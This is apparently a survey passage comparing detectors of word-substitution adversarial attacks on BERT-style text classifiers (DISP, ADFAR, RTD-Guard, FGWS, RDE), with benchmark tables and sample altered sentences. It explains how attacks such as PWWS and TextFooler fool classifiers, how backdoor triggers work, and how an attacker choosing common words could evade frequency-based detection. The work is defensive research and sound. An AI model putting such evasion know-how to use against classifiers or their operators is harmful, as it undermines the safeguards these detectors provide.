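Zhou and colleagues also tried DISP on a task where the classifier judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. One alteration per sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 85% to 12%, and DISP raised it to 55%. These figures are hard to interpret because an alteration can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so the classifier may have been right to change its label.

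### From flagged words to flagged texts

The simplest way to turn word labels into a decision about the whole text is to flag the text if any word is flagged. But small errors add up. If the discriminator wrongly flags a share q of innocent words and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a clean text of n words with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The two lengths below are the medians for SST-2 and IMDb.

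| | 16 words | 161 words |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts flagged when q = 1% | 15% | 80% |
| Highest q for a 10% false positive rate | 0.66% | 0.065% |

For IMDb, the discriminator would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,500 unaltered words. Real errors probably cluster in texts with slang or unusual names, so they would affect fewer texts than the formula predicts.

Correct detections add up in the same way. If detections are independent, a discriminator that finds only 21% of altered words will flag at least one of them in 90% of texts with ten altered words. The any-word rule should therefore catch most heavily altered texts but also flag many clean ones.

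Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, tested DISP with this rule on equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. It caught 92% of the adversarial texts on MR, a dataset of short film reviews, and 94% on SST-2. The reported precision implies that it also flagged 43% of the clean texts on MR, and the recall and F1 imply 64% on SST-2.

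An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged words, or by scoring each text by its most suspicious word and setting the threshold on clean texts of similar length. The operator can also replace the suspicious words and check whether the classifier's confidence changes. An unaltered word that DISP flags then matters only if the label depends on it.

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) tested DISP on four synonym attacks, mostly as a benchmark for their own frequency-based detector, which usually beat it. DISP caught 64% to 88% of successful attacks on IMDb at a false positive rate of 9.4%, and 57% to 69% on SST-2 at 11.9%.

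One of their examples shows that DISP can recover the label despite making mistakes. PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which switched the classifier's label from positive to negative. DISP replaced "impertinent" with "little" but missed "odoriferous". It also changed "a" to "the", perhaps because "a impertinent" is ungrammatical. The classifier labeled the result, "the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", positive again with 79.3% confidence.

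### ADFAR: one decision for the whole text

Bao and colleagues avoid accumulating word errors by training a detector on whole texts. Their system, ADFAR, adds a second output to the victim classifier that predicts whether the text is adversarial. Both this prediction and the label prediction use the same BERT vector for the text. Training minimises the sum of the two outputs' errors on clean texts and versions of them altered by TextFooler.

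When ADFAR flags a text, it replaces about 30% of the words with synonyms, starting with rare words and favouring common replacements, and then runs the classifier again. Texts it doesn't flag keep their first label.

The table compares the two detectors on the same task. The false positive rates follow from the published precision, recall and F1.

| | DISP, any-word rule | ADFAR |
|---|---|---|
| MR, TPR / FPR | 92% / 43% | 84% / 9% |
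| SST-2, TPR / FPR | 94% / 64% | 90% / 12% |
| Model parameters, including the classifier | 330 million | 110 million |
| Time per MR text (15.7 ms undefended) | 38.9 ms | 18.1 ms |

ADFAR is the better text-level detector here, although a different decision rule would have given DISP fewer false positives. DISP needs two extra BERT models, while ADFAR reuses the classifier's own. But ADFAR requires retraining the victim classifier, so customers of a commercial service can't use it, and it doesn't show which words look suspicious.

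The detector in ADFAR mainly protects accuracy on clean texts. When Bao and colleagues randomised every MR review, the classifier was right on 72.8% of texts under TextFooler attack and 85.0% of clean ones. When they randomised only the reviews that the detector flagged, those figures were 66.0% and 86.6%. Accuracy under attack falls because attacked texts that the detector misses are not randomised.

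### Unfamiliar attacks, fluent swaps and the cost of training data

A trained discriminator should work best on alterations like those in its training data. The published tests mostly use different attacks of the same kind as those in training. For example, ADFAR was trained only on TextFooler, but it raised accuracy on MR from 34% to 74% under PWWS and from 21% to 70% under a genetic search attack. All three attacks replace words with similar ones.

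Wang and colleagues, who include the ADFAR team, trained one BERT detector on four attacks together: one that misspells words, two that substitute words and one that rephrases sentences. They report that it performed about as well on three attacks that were not in the training set. Those three also change characters, words or sentences, so the result is good evidence that the detector can handle new attacks of known kinds, but weaker evidence that it can handle a new kind. Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on a different dataset instead. A version trained on IMDb gave 80.1% accuracy on altered SST-2 sentences, compared with 80.8% for the version trained on SST-2, but both datasets contain film reviews.

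A replacement that suits its context should be harder to detect, and DISP's poor results on nearby words fit this. But fluency made less difference when Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. BERT-Attack, like BAE, takes its replacements from a language model, and the detector's F1 against it ranged from 82% to 90% across datasets. F1 against TextFooler ranged from 85% to 93%, but on SST-2 TextFooler was harder to detect than BERT-Attack. A detector trained on a fluent attack can apparently learn other signs of it.

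Generating real attacks for training takes a lot of computation, though. For a 20-word sentence with three replacements, TextFooler may need 170 runs of the classifier: 20 to rank the words and 50 for each replacement. Attacking all 67,349 SST-2 training sentences could take 11 million runs, or about 50 hours at the 15.7 milliseconds per text that Bao and colleagues measured for BERT. Processing texts in batches would be faster, but the defender may have to repeat the work for each new attack. DISP's random alterations take much less computation. *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (2022) trains a detector first on artificially altered texts and then on adversarial ones.

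### RTD-Guard: using an existing discriminator

RTD-Guard, the 2026 detector from Zhu and colleagues, needs no adversarial training data because it uses a discriminator that already exists. It comes from ELECTRA, a language model that Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, trained by a method called replaced token detection:

1. Mask tokens at random, typically 15% of the text.
2. Let a small language model, the generator, fill each gap by sampling from the words it considers likely.
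3. Train a larger model, the discriminator, to label every token in the result as original or replaced. If the generator happens to choose the original word, that word counts as original.

Like DISP's, the discriminator computes a contextual vector for each token and applies a logistic regression to it. Clark and colleagues wanted to train general-purpose language models with less compute and were not trying to improve security.

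Other researchers had already used ELECTRA against backdoors, where an attacker plants trigger words in the training data so that the trained classifier assigns a chosen label whenever a trigger appears. *BFClass* (2021) finds the most suspicious word in each training text and looks for words that recur with one label, so an isolated error does little harm. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) uses the any-word rule, but only to double-check texts that another detector has flagged. This check removed false alarms but also let some poisoned texts through.

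RTD-Guard combines ELECTRA's word scores with the victim classifier's confidence. For an incoming text x:

1. Run ELECTRA's discriminator, without further training, to get a replacement probability for every token.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities to make a second text, x_m.
3. Query the victim classifier with both texts. Let c be the label it gives to x.
4. Compute S = (confidence in c for x − confidence in c for x_m)².
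5. Flag x if S exceeds a threshold, by default 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. This changed the classifier's label from Science/Technology to World, with a confidence of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" in the headline. The classifier then returned to Science/Technology with a confidence of 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for World. S is therefore at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above the threshold.

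Zhu and colleagues square the difference to amplify large changes. Squaring doesn't change AUC, or TPR at a fixed FPR, because it leaves the texts in the same order. The fixed threshold matters more when a classifier has many classes. If the winning label's confidence is only 0.25, it can't fall by 0.3, so the operator would need a lower threshold.

### Does random replacement resemble an attack?

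Zhu and colleagues argue that ELECTRA's training resembles an attack, since in both cases a program substitutes words and the discriminator has to find them. They acknowledge that the generator replaces random words, while an attacker targets the ones that matter to the classifier. This difference may not be serious, because ELECTRA learns from every token in the text, including the words an attacker would target.

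The choice of replacement is a bigger difference. In a given context, let p(w) be the probability that real text contains the word w, and g(w) the probability that the generator would propose it. The generator fills a share m = 0.15 of positions. If the surrounding words are intact, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a perfect discriminator would assign to w being a replacement:

odds = m g(w) (1 − p(w)) / [p(w) (1 − m + m g(w))].

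When both probabilities are small, this is approximately 0.18 × g(w)/p(w). The score therefore depends on how much more often the generator proposes a word than real writers use it:

| Word in context | p(w) | g(w) | Probability of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural synonym | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Rare but genuine name | 0.001% | 0.001% | 15% |
| Word that almost fits | 0.01% | 0.5% | 90% |

A perfect discriminator would thus have no basis for flagging a synonym that writers use as readily as the original word. It would flag words to which a small language model assigns high probability but which writers avoid. TextFooler often produces awkward words of this sort. ELECTRA's training data includes few words that neither writers nor the generator would use, so we can only learn how it responds to them by experiment.

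BAE provides a rough test of the claimed resemblance, since it also takes its replacements from a masked language model. If attacks were detectable because of their similarity to ELECTRA's generator, BAE should be the easiest of the four standard attacks to catch. With the largest ELECTRA model, it wasn't the easiest on any of the three datasets that Zhu and colleagues used. But the AUCs were close, and BAE keeps only replacements that help change the label, so its words are not typical samples from a language model.

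*BFClass* states that detecting triggers is almost the same task as detecting replaced tokens if a language model approximates the attacker well. A language model only partly approximates a synonym attack. ELECTRA probably works because many attacks leave awkward words in the text, and an attack that found natural replacements would remove most of that signal.

### Ablations and run time

Zhu and colleagues varied three parts of the design. First, instead of masking the suspicious words, they tried deleting them, replacing them with an "unknown word" marker and letting a language model fill the gaps on AG News. None of these alternatives lowered AUC by more than 1.3 points, so which words are selected probably matters more than how they are handled.

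The RTD-Guard paper also compares ELECTRA's choice of words with that of GradMask, a detector that uses the classifier's gradients to find the words that most influence the label. As GradMask masks more words, its F1 falls, mainly because of false alarms, while the F1 of RTD-Guard, which masks the words ELECTRA picks, stays stable or improves. In a clean review, the most influential word may be "superb", and masking it changes the classifier's confidence just as masking an adversarial word would. ELECTRA is more likely to pick a name or a connecting word, which seldom affects sentiment. A name can reveal the topic of a news item, though, so ELECTRA's choices should be less effective at preventing false alarms on AG News.

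These tests don't include a comparison with masking five random words, which would show how much of the result depends on finding the altered words and how much on adversarial texts being easy to disrupt. The examples suggest that finding every altered word is unnecessary. In a sports item with about a dozen altered words, RTD-Guard left "decorating" (for "medal") and "routing bicycles" (for "road cycling") in place, but masking a few others restored the correct label with 98% confidence.

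Finally, they tried three sizes of ELECTRA. For each size, the table gives the AUC and the total time to process 2,444 texts in the TextFooler test on AG News.

| ELECTRA model | Parameters | AUC, TextFooler | AUC, BAE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 million | 97.7% | 95.2% | 28.8 s |
| Base | 110 million | 98.1% | 97.1% | 33.1 s |
| Large | 335 million | 98.4% | 97.8% | 35.3 s |

Zhu and colleagues report that performance improves steadily with model size across all datasets and attacks, but their results include exceptions. On IMDb, the small model's AUC against TextFooler-adjusted was 96.7%, slightly above the large model's 96.5%. On Yelp, the base model did a little better than the large one against TextFooler and PWWS.

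The victim classifier alone takes 8.9 seconds for the same 2,444 texts, so the large version of RTD-Guard quadruples the processing time. The total is still only about 14 milliseconds per text, and one of the two queries provides the label the operator needs anyway.

RTD-Guard probably works less well on short texts. Masking five tokens hides about 3% of a 161-token review but almost a third of a 16-token sentence, which could easily change the label of a clean text. The datasets in these tests have median lengths of 44 words or more. RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained in the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues warn that without one it may miss attacks in multilingual input.

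## Frequency-based detection: replacing rare words with common ones

Frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS) detects adversarial text by replacing rare words with common synonyms and measuring how far the victim classifier's confidence falls. Unlike DISP, it needs no extra language models, only a table of word counts, a source of synonyms and one extra query to the classifier. Mozes and colleagues based it on their finding that word-substitution attacks usually insert rarer words than the ones they remove.

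### The frequency gap

Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa classifiers on 2,000 IMDb reviews and on all 1,821 sentences of the SST-2 test set. They then counted how often each removed word and each inserted word occurred in the classifier's training data.

The experiments used four attacks. PWWS and a genetic search are serious attacks, and the other two, RANDOM and PRIORITIZED, are simple baselines. Both baselines pick words at random. RANDOM replaces them with random WordNet synonyms, while PRIORITIZED chooses the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence in the true label.

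The table gives the average natural logarithm of the counts, so a difference of 1 means one word is about 2.7 times as common as the other. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. The last two columns leave out inserted words that never occur in the training data.

| Dataset and attack | Removed words | Inserted words | d | Inserted, known words only | d |
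|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, RANDOM | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb, PRIORITIZED | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb, genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2, RANDOM | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2, PRIORITIZED | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2, genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

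For PWWS on IMDb, the average log frequency falls from 6.9 for removed words to 4.4 for inserted words. A typical removed word occurs about 1,000 times in the training data, and a typical inserted word about 80 times. Excluding words that never appear in the training data raises the count for inserted words to about 150, so the gap on IMDb is mostly between common words and rarer ones that do appear there. On SST-2, more than half the gap comes from unseen words, and excluding them lowers d to between 0.4 and 0.6.

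Even at d = 1.0, the frequencies of inserted and removed words overlap a lot. If the log counts follow bell curves with equal spread, a random inserted word is rarer than a random removed word only 76% of the time at d = 1.0 and 61% of the time at d = 0.4. Clean texts also contain many rare words. A detector that only counted rare words would therefore make many mistakes, which is why FGWS also checks whether those words affect the label.

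The pattern is clearer for whole texts. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran six word-level attacks on three kinds of classifier, using film reviews and news. The attacks lowered the average word frequency in 91% of the adversarial texts and raised it in 8%.

### Why synonym search finds rare words

RANDOM is not designed to fool the classifier, yet it produces the largest gap, so most of the gap must come from how attacks pick synonyms from a list.

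Common words appear more often than rare ones in running text, but a list of synonyms includes each word only once. Suppose three words share a meaning and occur 900, 90 and 10 times in the training data. Reviewers expressing that meaning use the most common word 90% of the time, the middle word 9% and the rarest 1%. A random synonym is always rarer than the most common word, rarer than the middle word half the time, and never rarer than the rarest. Whatever the classifier, a random replacement is therefore rarer than the original in 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 94.5% of cases, and the average log count falls from 6.6 to 3.5.

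WordNet makes the effect stronger because it lists synonyms for every sense of a word. "Impertinent" is a synonym for "smart" in "don't get smart with me", but PWWS doesn't check which sense the sentence needs. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four word-substitution attack methods, using human ratings of individual swaps and a probabilistic analysis, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning. If so, many of the texts that FGWS detects are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

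Attacks may also end up with rare words because they look for damaging swaps, and a classifier learns little about words it has rarely seen. When Lu and colleagues made random substitutions in IMDb reviews, classifiers were less accurate if the swaps lowered the average word frequency than if they raised it.

The RANDOM and PRIORITIZED attacks differ only in how they choose the synonym, so comparing them shows how much that choice affects the rarity of the inserted words. With RoBERTa on IMDb, choosing the most damaging synonym did not make the inserted words any rarer (3.6 compared with 3.4). With an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, it lowered the average from 3.5 to 2.8. Rare words seem to be a particular weakness of the older model, but RoBERTa's gap comes almost entirely from the synonym lists.

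### The algorithm

Let φ(w) be the natural logarithm of word w's count in the training data, and let f(X)_y be the classifier's confidence in label y for a text X. FGWS uses a threshold δ for word frequency and a threshold γ for the change in confidence.

1. Run the classifier on the incoming text X, and record its label y and its confidence f(X)_y.
2. Collect the rare words: X_E = {x in X : φ(x) < δ}.
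3. For each rare word x, build a set of candidates S(x) from its WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours in GloVe, a published set of word vectors.
4. Pick the most common candidate, x′ = argmax φ(w) over all w in S(x). Replace x with x′ if φ(x′) > φ(x). Call the resulting text X′.
5. Run the classifier on X′, and flag the original text if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

Mozes and colleagues set K to the average number of WordNet synonyms per word, which was 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2.

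The previous section described how PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa labelled the original positive with 99.9% confidence and the altered version negative with 56.3%. FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which restored the original sentence exactly. Confidence in "negative" fell from 56.3% to 0.1%, so

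f(X)_y − f(X′)_y = 0.563 − 0.001 = 0.562.

DISP's repair of the same sentence left 20.7% confidence in "negative", a smaller fall of 0.356.

As with DISP, the replacement does not have to be the original word. The genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", which switched the label from negative to positive with 88.7% confidence. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", which returned the label to negative with 91.3% confidence. This was higher than the 74.5% for the original sentence, perhaps because "annoying" is a more familiar complaint than "bothersome".

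In longer texts, FGWS also changes words that the attacker never touched. PWWS made the classifier label a favourable film review negative by swapping four words, including "good" in "good fun", which became "undecomposed fun". FGWS restored "good", but it also changed "identifying traits" to "place traits", presumably because "place" can mean "identify". Despite this mistake, the classifier's confidence in "negative" fell from 60.1% to 11.1%.

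### Setting the two thresholds

If δ is too low, the attacker's words stay in the text. If it is too high, FGWS also replaces many ordinary words, and the classifier's confidence changes even on clean texts. The operator then has to raise γ to avoid false alarms, which lets more attacks through.

Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean texts in a validation set, which held 1,000 reviews for IMDb and 872 sentences for SST-2. Choosing γ this way needs no adversarial examples. To choose δ, they attacked the validation texts with PRIORITIZED and tried eleven values, spaced ten percentiles apart from the lowest word frequency to the highest. They kept the value that gave the best detection.

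FGWS therefore needs adversarial examples for tuning, but the defender can generate them with a simple program and does not have to know which attack is coming. In their benchmark, Yoo and colleagues instead tuned δ separately on examples of each attack they tested. A defender facing an unknown attack could not do this, so their results may somewhat overstate FGWS's performance.

At stricter false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacks on IMDb, depending on the attack and the rate, and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2.

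### Comparison with DISP

Mozes and colleagues tested DISP and FGWS on the same attacks against RoBERTa. The false positive rates were almost equal, at 9.4% for DISP and 9.3% for FGWS on IMDb, and 11.9% and 11.4% on SST-2. The table gives percentages, with DISP on the left of each pair and FGWS on the right. "Restored accuracy" is the classifier's accuracy after the detector has replaced words in the attacked texts.

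| Dataset and attack | TPR | F1 | Accuracy under attack | Restored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, RANDOM | 63.6 / 83.5 | 73.6 / 86.6 | 87.3 | 89.2 / 91.0 |
| IMDb, PRIORITIZED | 87.8 / 92.0 | 89.0 / 91.4 | 41.5 | 81.0 / 85.9 |
| IMDb, genetic | 70.4 / 81.5 | 78.3 / 85.4 | 47.7 | 74.1 / 80.6 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 66.2 / 76.4 | 75.4 / 82.3 | 41.0 | 68.7 / 75.4 |
| SST-2, RANDOM | 66.2 / 61.3 | 74.4 / 71.0 | 87.2 | 86.6 / 90.0 |
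| SST-2, PRIORITIZED | 69.1 / 74.7 | 76.3 / 80.3 | 68.9 | 80.8 / 84.8 |
| SST-2, genetic | 57.2 / 57.0 | 67.7 / 67.7 | 40.8 | 60.1 / 61.7 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 59.6 / 65.6 | 69.6 / 74.2 | 57.4 | 71.0 / 78.2 |

On IMDb, FGWS detects more adversarial examples than DISP for every attack, leading by 10 to 20 points on three of the four. On SST-2 the two are closer, and DISP is better against RANDOM. FGWS restores more accuracy than DISP in all eight tests. It does best against PRIORITIZED on both datasets, but Mozes and colleagues tuned it on that attack, so the results for the other attacks are a fairer measure of its performance.

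In later tests by a different team, FGWS again outperformed DISP. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) compared the two methods on three datasets, three classifiers and five attacks, including PWWS and TextFooler. Averaged over the attacks, FGWS had the higher F1 in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, though its lead was only 0.2 points with an older type of classifier on AG News.

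### Does frequency matter, or would any synonym do?

Replacing words might break an attack regardless of which new words are used. To test this, Mozes and colleagues used a baseline called naive word substitutions (NWS), which replaces only words absent from the training data with randomly chosen related words that do occur there. They tried it on two older designs, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). The table gives F1 in percent, with NWS on the left and FGWS on the right.

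| Attack | CNN, IMDb | LSTM, IMDb | CNN, SST-2 | LSTM, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 75.2 / 83.5 | 80.5 / 83.9 | 71.4 / 69.2 | 69.2 / 62.2 |
| PRIORITIZED | 71.5 / 89.3 | 62.4 / 86.6 | 54.8 / 67.8 | 54.9 / 67.3 |
| Genetic | 37.9 / 83.5 | 34.3 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 60.3 | 51.2 / 62.8 |
| PWWS | 45.4 / 83.9 | 41.7 / 77.4 | 55.1 / 63.9 | 55.9 / 63.4 |

FGWS restores far more accuracy than NWS against the stronger attacks on IMDb. PWWS cut the CNN's accuracy on that dataset from 86.0% to 10.2%. NWS raised it to 27.4%, and FGWS raised it to 70.2%. The difference is smaller on SST-2, where more of the inserted words are absent from the training data, so NWS can replace them.

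But in this test, FGWS replaces more words than NWS and also picks the most common candidate instead of a random one. Either difference could account for the improvement.

Wang, Xiong and He supply some of the missing evidence, because their own detector replaces many words without favouring common synonyms. Randomized substitution and vote (RS&V) sets aside the most common 2% of words in most of their tests, then replaces 60% to 80% of a text's words with random synonyms. It does this 25 times and adds up the classifier's scores for the 25 versions. If the total favours a different label from the original text's, RS&V flags the text. These are the average F1 scores for BERT over the five attacks:

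| Dataset | DISP | FGWS | RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 78.9% | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| IMDb | 79.6% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers (questions by topic) | 76.0% | 88.8% | 93.0% |

A detector thus doesn't need to choose common words if it changes enough of the text and averages over many attempts. This result, like the random changes in the previous section, suggests that adversarial texts are fragile in general. Using word frequency does reduce the number of classifier queries, from 26 per text for RS&V to two for FGWS.

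### The effect on clean texts

An operator might want to apply the replacements to every text without first deciding which texts are adversarial. Mozes and colleagues found that this caused little loss of accuracy on long texts. On IMDb, accuracy did not change for the CNN, rose by 1.0 percentage point for the LSTM and fell by 0.2 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, it fell by 1.8 points for the CNN, 2.9 for the LSTM and 1.8 for RoBERTa, probably because a bad replacement does more damage in a short sentence.

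These averages can hide changes in individual texts, since correcting one label offsets making another wrong. One genuine IMDb review said "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd", and RoBERTa labelled it positive with 99.4% confidence. FGWS changed this to "i disagree recommend this dvd" and made several other replacements, such as "win" for "consolation". RoBERTa then labelled the review negative with 50.1% confidence, so FGWS wrongly flagged it as adversarial.

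GloVe is a likely cause of such errors. It places words that appear in similar contexts close together, so opposites and unrelated names can be neighbours. In a sentence about "a tony hawk skating video", FGWS changed the skateboarder's name to "kevin pitch". Vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, like those in TextFooler, might prevent some of these errors.

### Where FGWS should fail

FGWS can only undo a swap if the inserted word is rarer than δ. Because δ is fixed, an inserted word can be much rarer than the one it replaced and still be too common for FGWS to replace. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack changed "just the same old killings" to "just the same ancient killings", and the label switched to positive with 53.5% confidence. "Old" has a log frequency of 8.03 and "ancient" 5.06, so "old" is about 19 times as common. But FGWS changed nothing in the review, so the classifier's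 confidence was the same before and after, and FGWS missed the attack.

An attacker could go further and use only replacements as common as the original words. When Mozes and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, the attacks became substantially weaker because they had fewer candidates to choose from. They gave no figures and left open whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded. The restriction hinders an attacker who depends on synonym lists, but the test does not show that FGWS is safe from one who accepts weaker attacks.

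People find common replacements more easily than programs do. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 film reviews that 43 crowdworkers had altered to fool RoBERTa, keeping only those whose sentiment other readers judged unchanged. They compared these with automated attacks on the same reviews:

| Attacker | Average fall in log frequency | d |
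|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 0.8 |

A word removed by TextFooler was typically about 12 times as common as its replacement, but when people chose the replacements, the ratio was only about 1.8. People choose from their own vocabulary and can judge whether a word suits the sentence. They needed about 11 queries to the classifier per text. FGWS would probably miss many of the human swaps, although the study did not test this.

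Some automatically generated texts reverse the pattern. *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity* (2019) examined machine-generated text that used slightly more common words than the human version, such as "responses" (about 19 million occurrences in a large web corpus) instead of "reactions" (about 7 million). Yoo and colleagues found that FGWS also does worse on BAE and TextFooler-adjusted, whose substitutions are subtler.

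Counting pairs of words could recover part of the lost signal. In one example from Lu and colleagues, an attack changed "impressed by" to "stunning by". A count of single words would not reveal the swap, because "stunning" occurs 22 times in the training data and "impressed" 6 times, but the pair "stunning by" never occurs there. Across all six attacks, the average frequency of word pairs fell in 93.5% of adversarial texts and rose in 3.9%, about half the share of texts in which the average frequency of single words rose. Lu and colleagues used pairs to train more robust classifiers but did not build a detector from them.

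Misspelled words are usually rare enough to qualify for replacement, but FGWS may not find a substitute. WordNet has no synonyms for them, and GloVe has vectors only for misspellings that were common in its training text. FGWS did correct "cheesey" to "cheesy" in one clean review, but it would be more likely to leave a random typing error in the text. Mozes and colleagues designed FGWS only for word-level attacks and acknowledge that DISP, which is also trained on character-level changes, is more general.

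Replacing a rare word can cause a false alarm when the word is central to the meaning of an unaltered text, as happened with "wholeheartedly". It doesn't cause one if the replacement supports the same label. In a review that called a film "plotless", FGWS substituted "unwatchable", and RoBERTa's confidence in "negative" stayed at 99.9%.

The risk should be greater for texts from another domain. FGWS takes its word counts from the classifier's training data, so with a classifier trained on film reviews, it would treat "overcooked" and "succulent" as rare, although both are ordinary in restaurant reviews. FGWS would replace many such words and could easily exceed the 10% false positive rate that the operator set using film reviews. Mozes and colleagues did not test this. An operator could reset both thresholds using clean and attacked texts from the new domain, or add counts from a larger corpus.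 The added counts would stop FGWS from replacing ordinary words, but also from replacing inserted words that are common in general English and unfamiliar to the classifier.

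## The methods compared on the same attacks

A detector's score depends heavily on the attack, the length of the texts and the classifier it protects, so results from different papers are hard to compare. The benchmark that Yoo and colleagues released with RDE in 2022 comes closest to a common test. It covers four datasets (IMDB film reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, AG News items and SST-2 film-review sentences) and the four standard attacks (PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and TextFooler-adjusted).

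The attacks targeted four classifiers, but the detection tests use only BERT and RoBERTa. That would make 32 combinations, but on SST-2, TextFooler-adjusted succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 sentences. This was too few for a test with either classifier, so 30 combinations remain.

Yoo and colleagues generated the attacks in advance because some are slow. TextFooler-adjusted took up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 altered IMDB reviews. For each test, they took adversarial texts from one part of the test set and roughly as many clean texts from another, counting only attacks that changed the label. They set each detector's threshold to allow a false positive rate of 10%.

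### Results on word substitutions

The table gives results for BERT in percent, with AUC on the left of each pair and TPR on the right.

| Dataset and attack | Perplexity | FGWS | MLE | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 76.9 / 48.7 | 87.1 / 84.6 | 94.5 / 86.3 | 97.7 / 96.6 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 71.7 / 37.8 | 90.8 / 88.2 | 92.4 / 75.7 | 95.2 / 87.8 |
| IMDB, BAE | 67.3 / 27.0 | 70.9 / 62.1 | 93.7 / 81.8 | 96.9 / 93.8 |
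| IMDB, TextFooler-adjusted | 67.9 / 24.5 | 78.4 / 72.6 | 95.3 / 88.3 | 98.7 / 98.8 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 91.0 / 75.7 | 84.2 / 82.4 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 96.9 / 95.8 |
| AG News, BAE | 73.0 / 31.2 | 71.3 / 64.3 | 92.8 / 72.7 | 96.9 / 96.6 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 73.1 / 31.7 | 73.6 / 60.8 | 79.8 / 33.3 | 87.7 / 66.1 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 73.4 / 29.2 | 86.7 / 79.9 | 78.4 / 23.2 | 86.6 / 54.3 |
| SST-2, BAE | 67.0 / 22.2 | 60.3 / 34.7 | 76.8 / 32.6 | 81.0 / 48.0 |

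RDE has a higher AUC than the other three methods in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception is PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where the AUC of FGWS is 0.1 points higher, well within the variation between repeated runs. FGWS has a higher TPR than RDE in five combinations, all of which use PWWS.

FGWS relies on substituted words being rare, so it detects PWWS attacks better than BAE attacks. PWWS accepts any WordNet synonym, however rare, while BAE chooses words that have a high probability in context under a language model. On IMDB, FGWS's AUC falls from 90.8% under PWWS to 70.9% under BAE, while RDE's stays above 95%.

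As expected, perplexity also misses many fluent replacements. On AG News, it catches 76% of TextFooler attacks but only 31% of BAE attacks. Its AUC against TextFooler is much lower on SST-2 than on AG News, even though SST-2's short texts should make it the easiest dataset for this method, since one odd word changes the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one. Clean short texts probably also vary more in perplexity, because the average covers fewer tokens, and this could cancel out the advantage.

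On the three datasets with longer texts, RDE has its lowest AUC against PWWS. This may be because PWWS chooses its final word swap to lower the classifier's confidence as far as possible, while TextFooler chooses one that keeps the sentence similar to the original. The PWWS swap is therefore more likely to push the text well past the decision boundary.

RDE does best on IMDB against TextFooler-adjusted, whose word swaps are the hardest for a reader to notice. But this attack changed BERT's label on only 11% of the IMDB reviews it tried. Those reviews were probably already close to BERT's decision boundary, and the altered versions stayed close to it.

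Every method does worse on SST-2 than on IMDB. Under TextFooler, MLE's TPR falls by 53 points, RDE's by about 30 and FGWS's by 24. Under PWWS, FGWS's TPR falls by only 8 points. Mozes and colleagues found that more than half the frequency gap on SST-2 comes from inserted words that never occur in the training data, and FGWS can replace those words.

### The same AUC with different detection rates

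On SST-2 with BERT, FGWS and RDE have almost the same AUC against PWWS (86.7% and 86.6%), but FGWS catches 80% of the attacks at a 10% FPR and RDE only 54%. RDE makes up for this by ranking the texts below the threshold much better than chance. If each detector ranked those texts at random, RDE's AUC would be only 69% to 75%, while FGWS's would be 81% to 89%, a range that includes its actual AUC.

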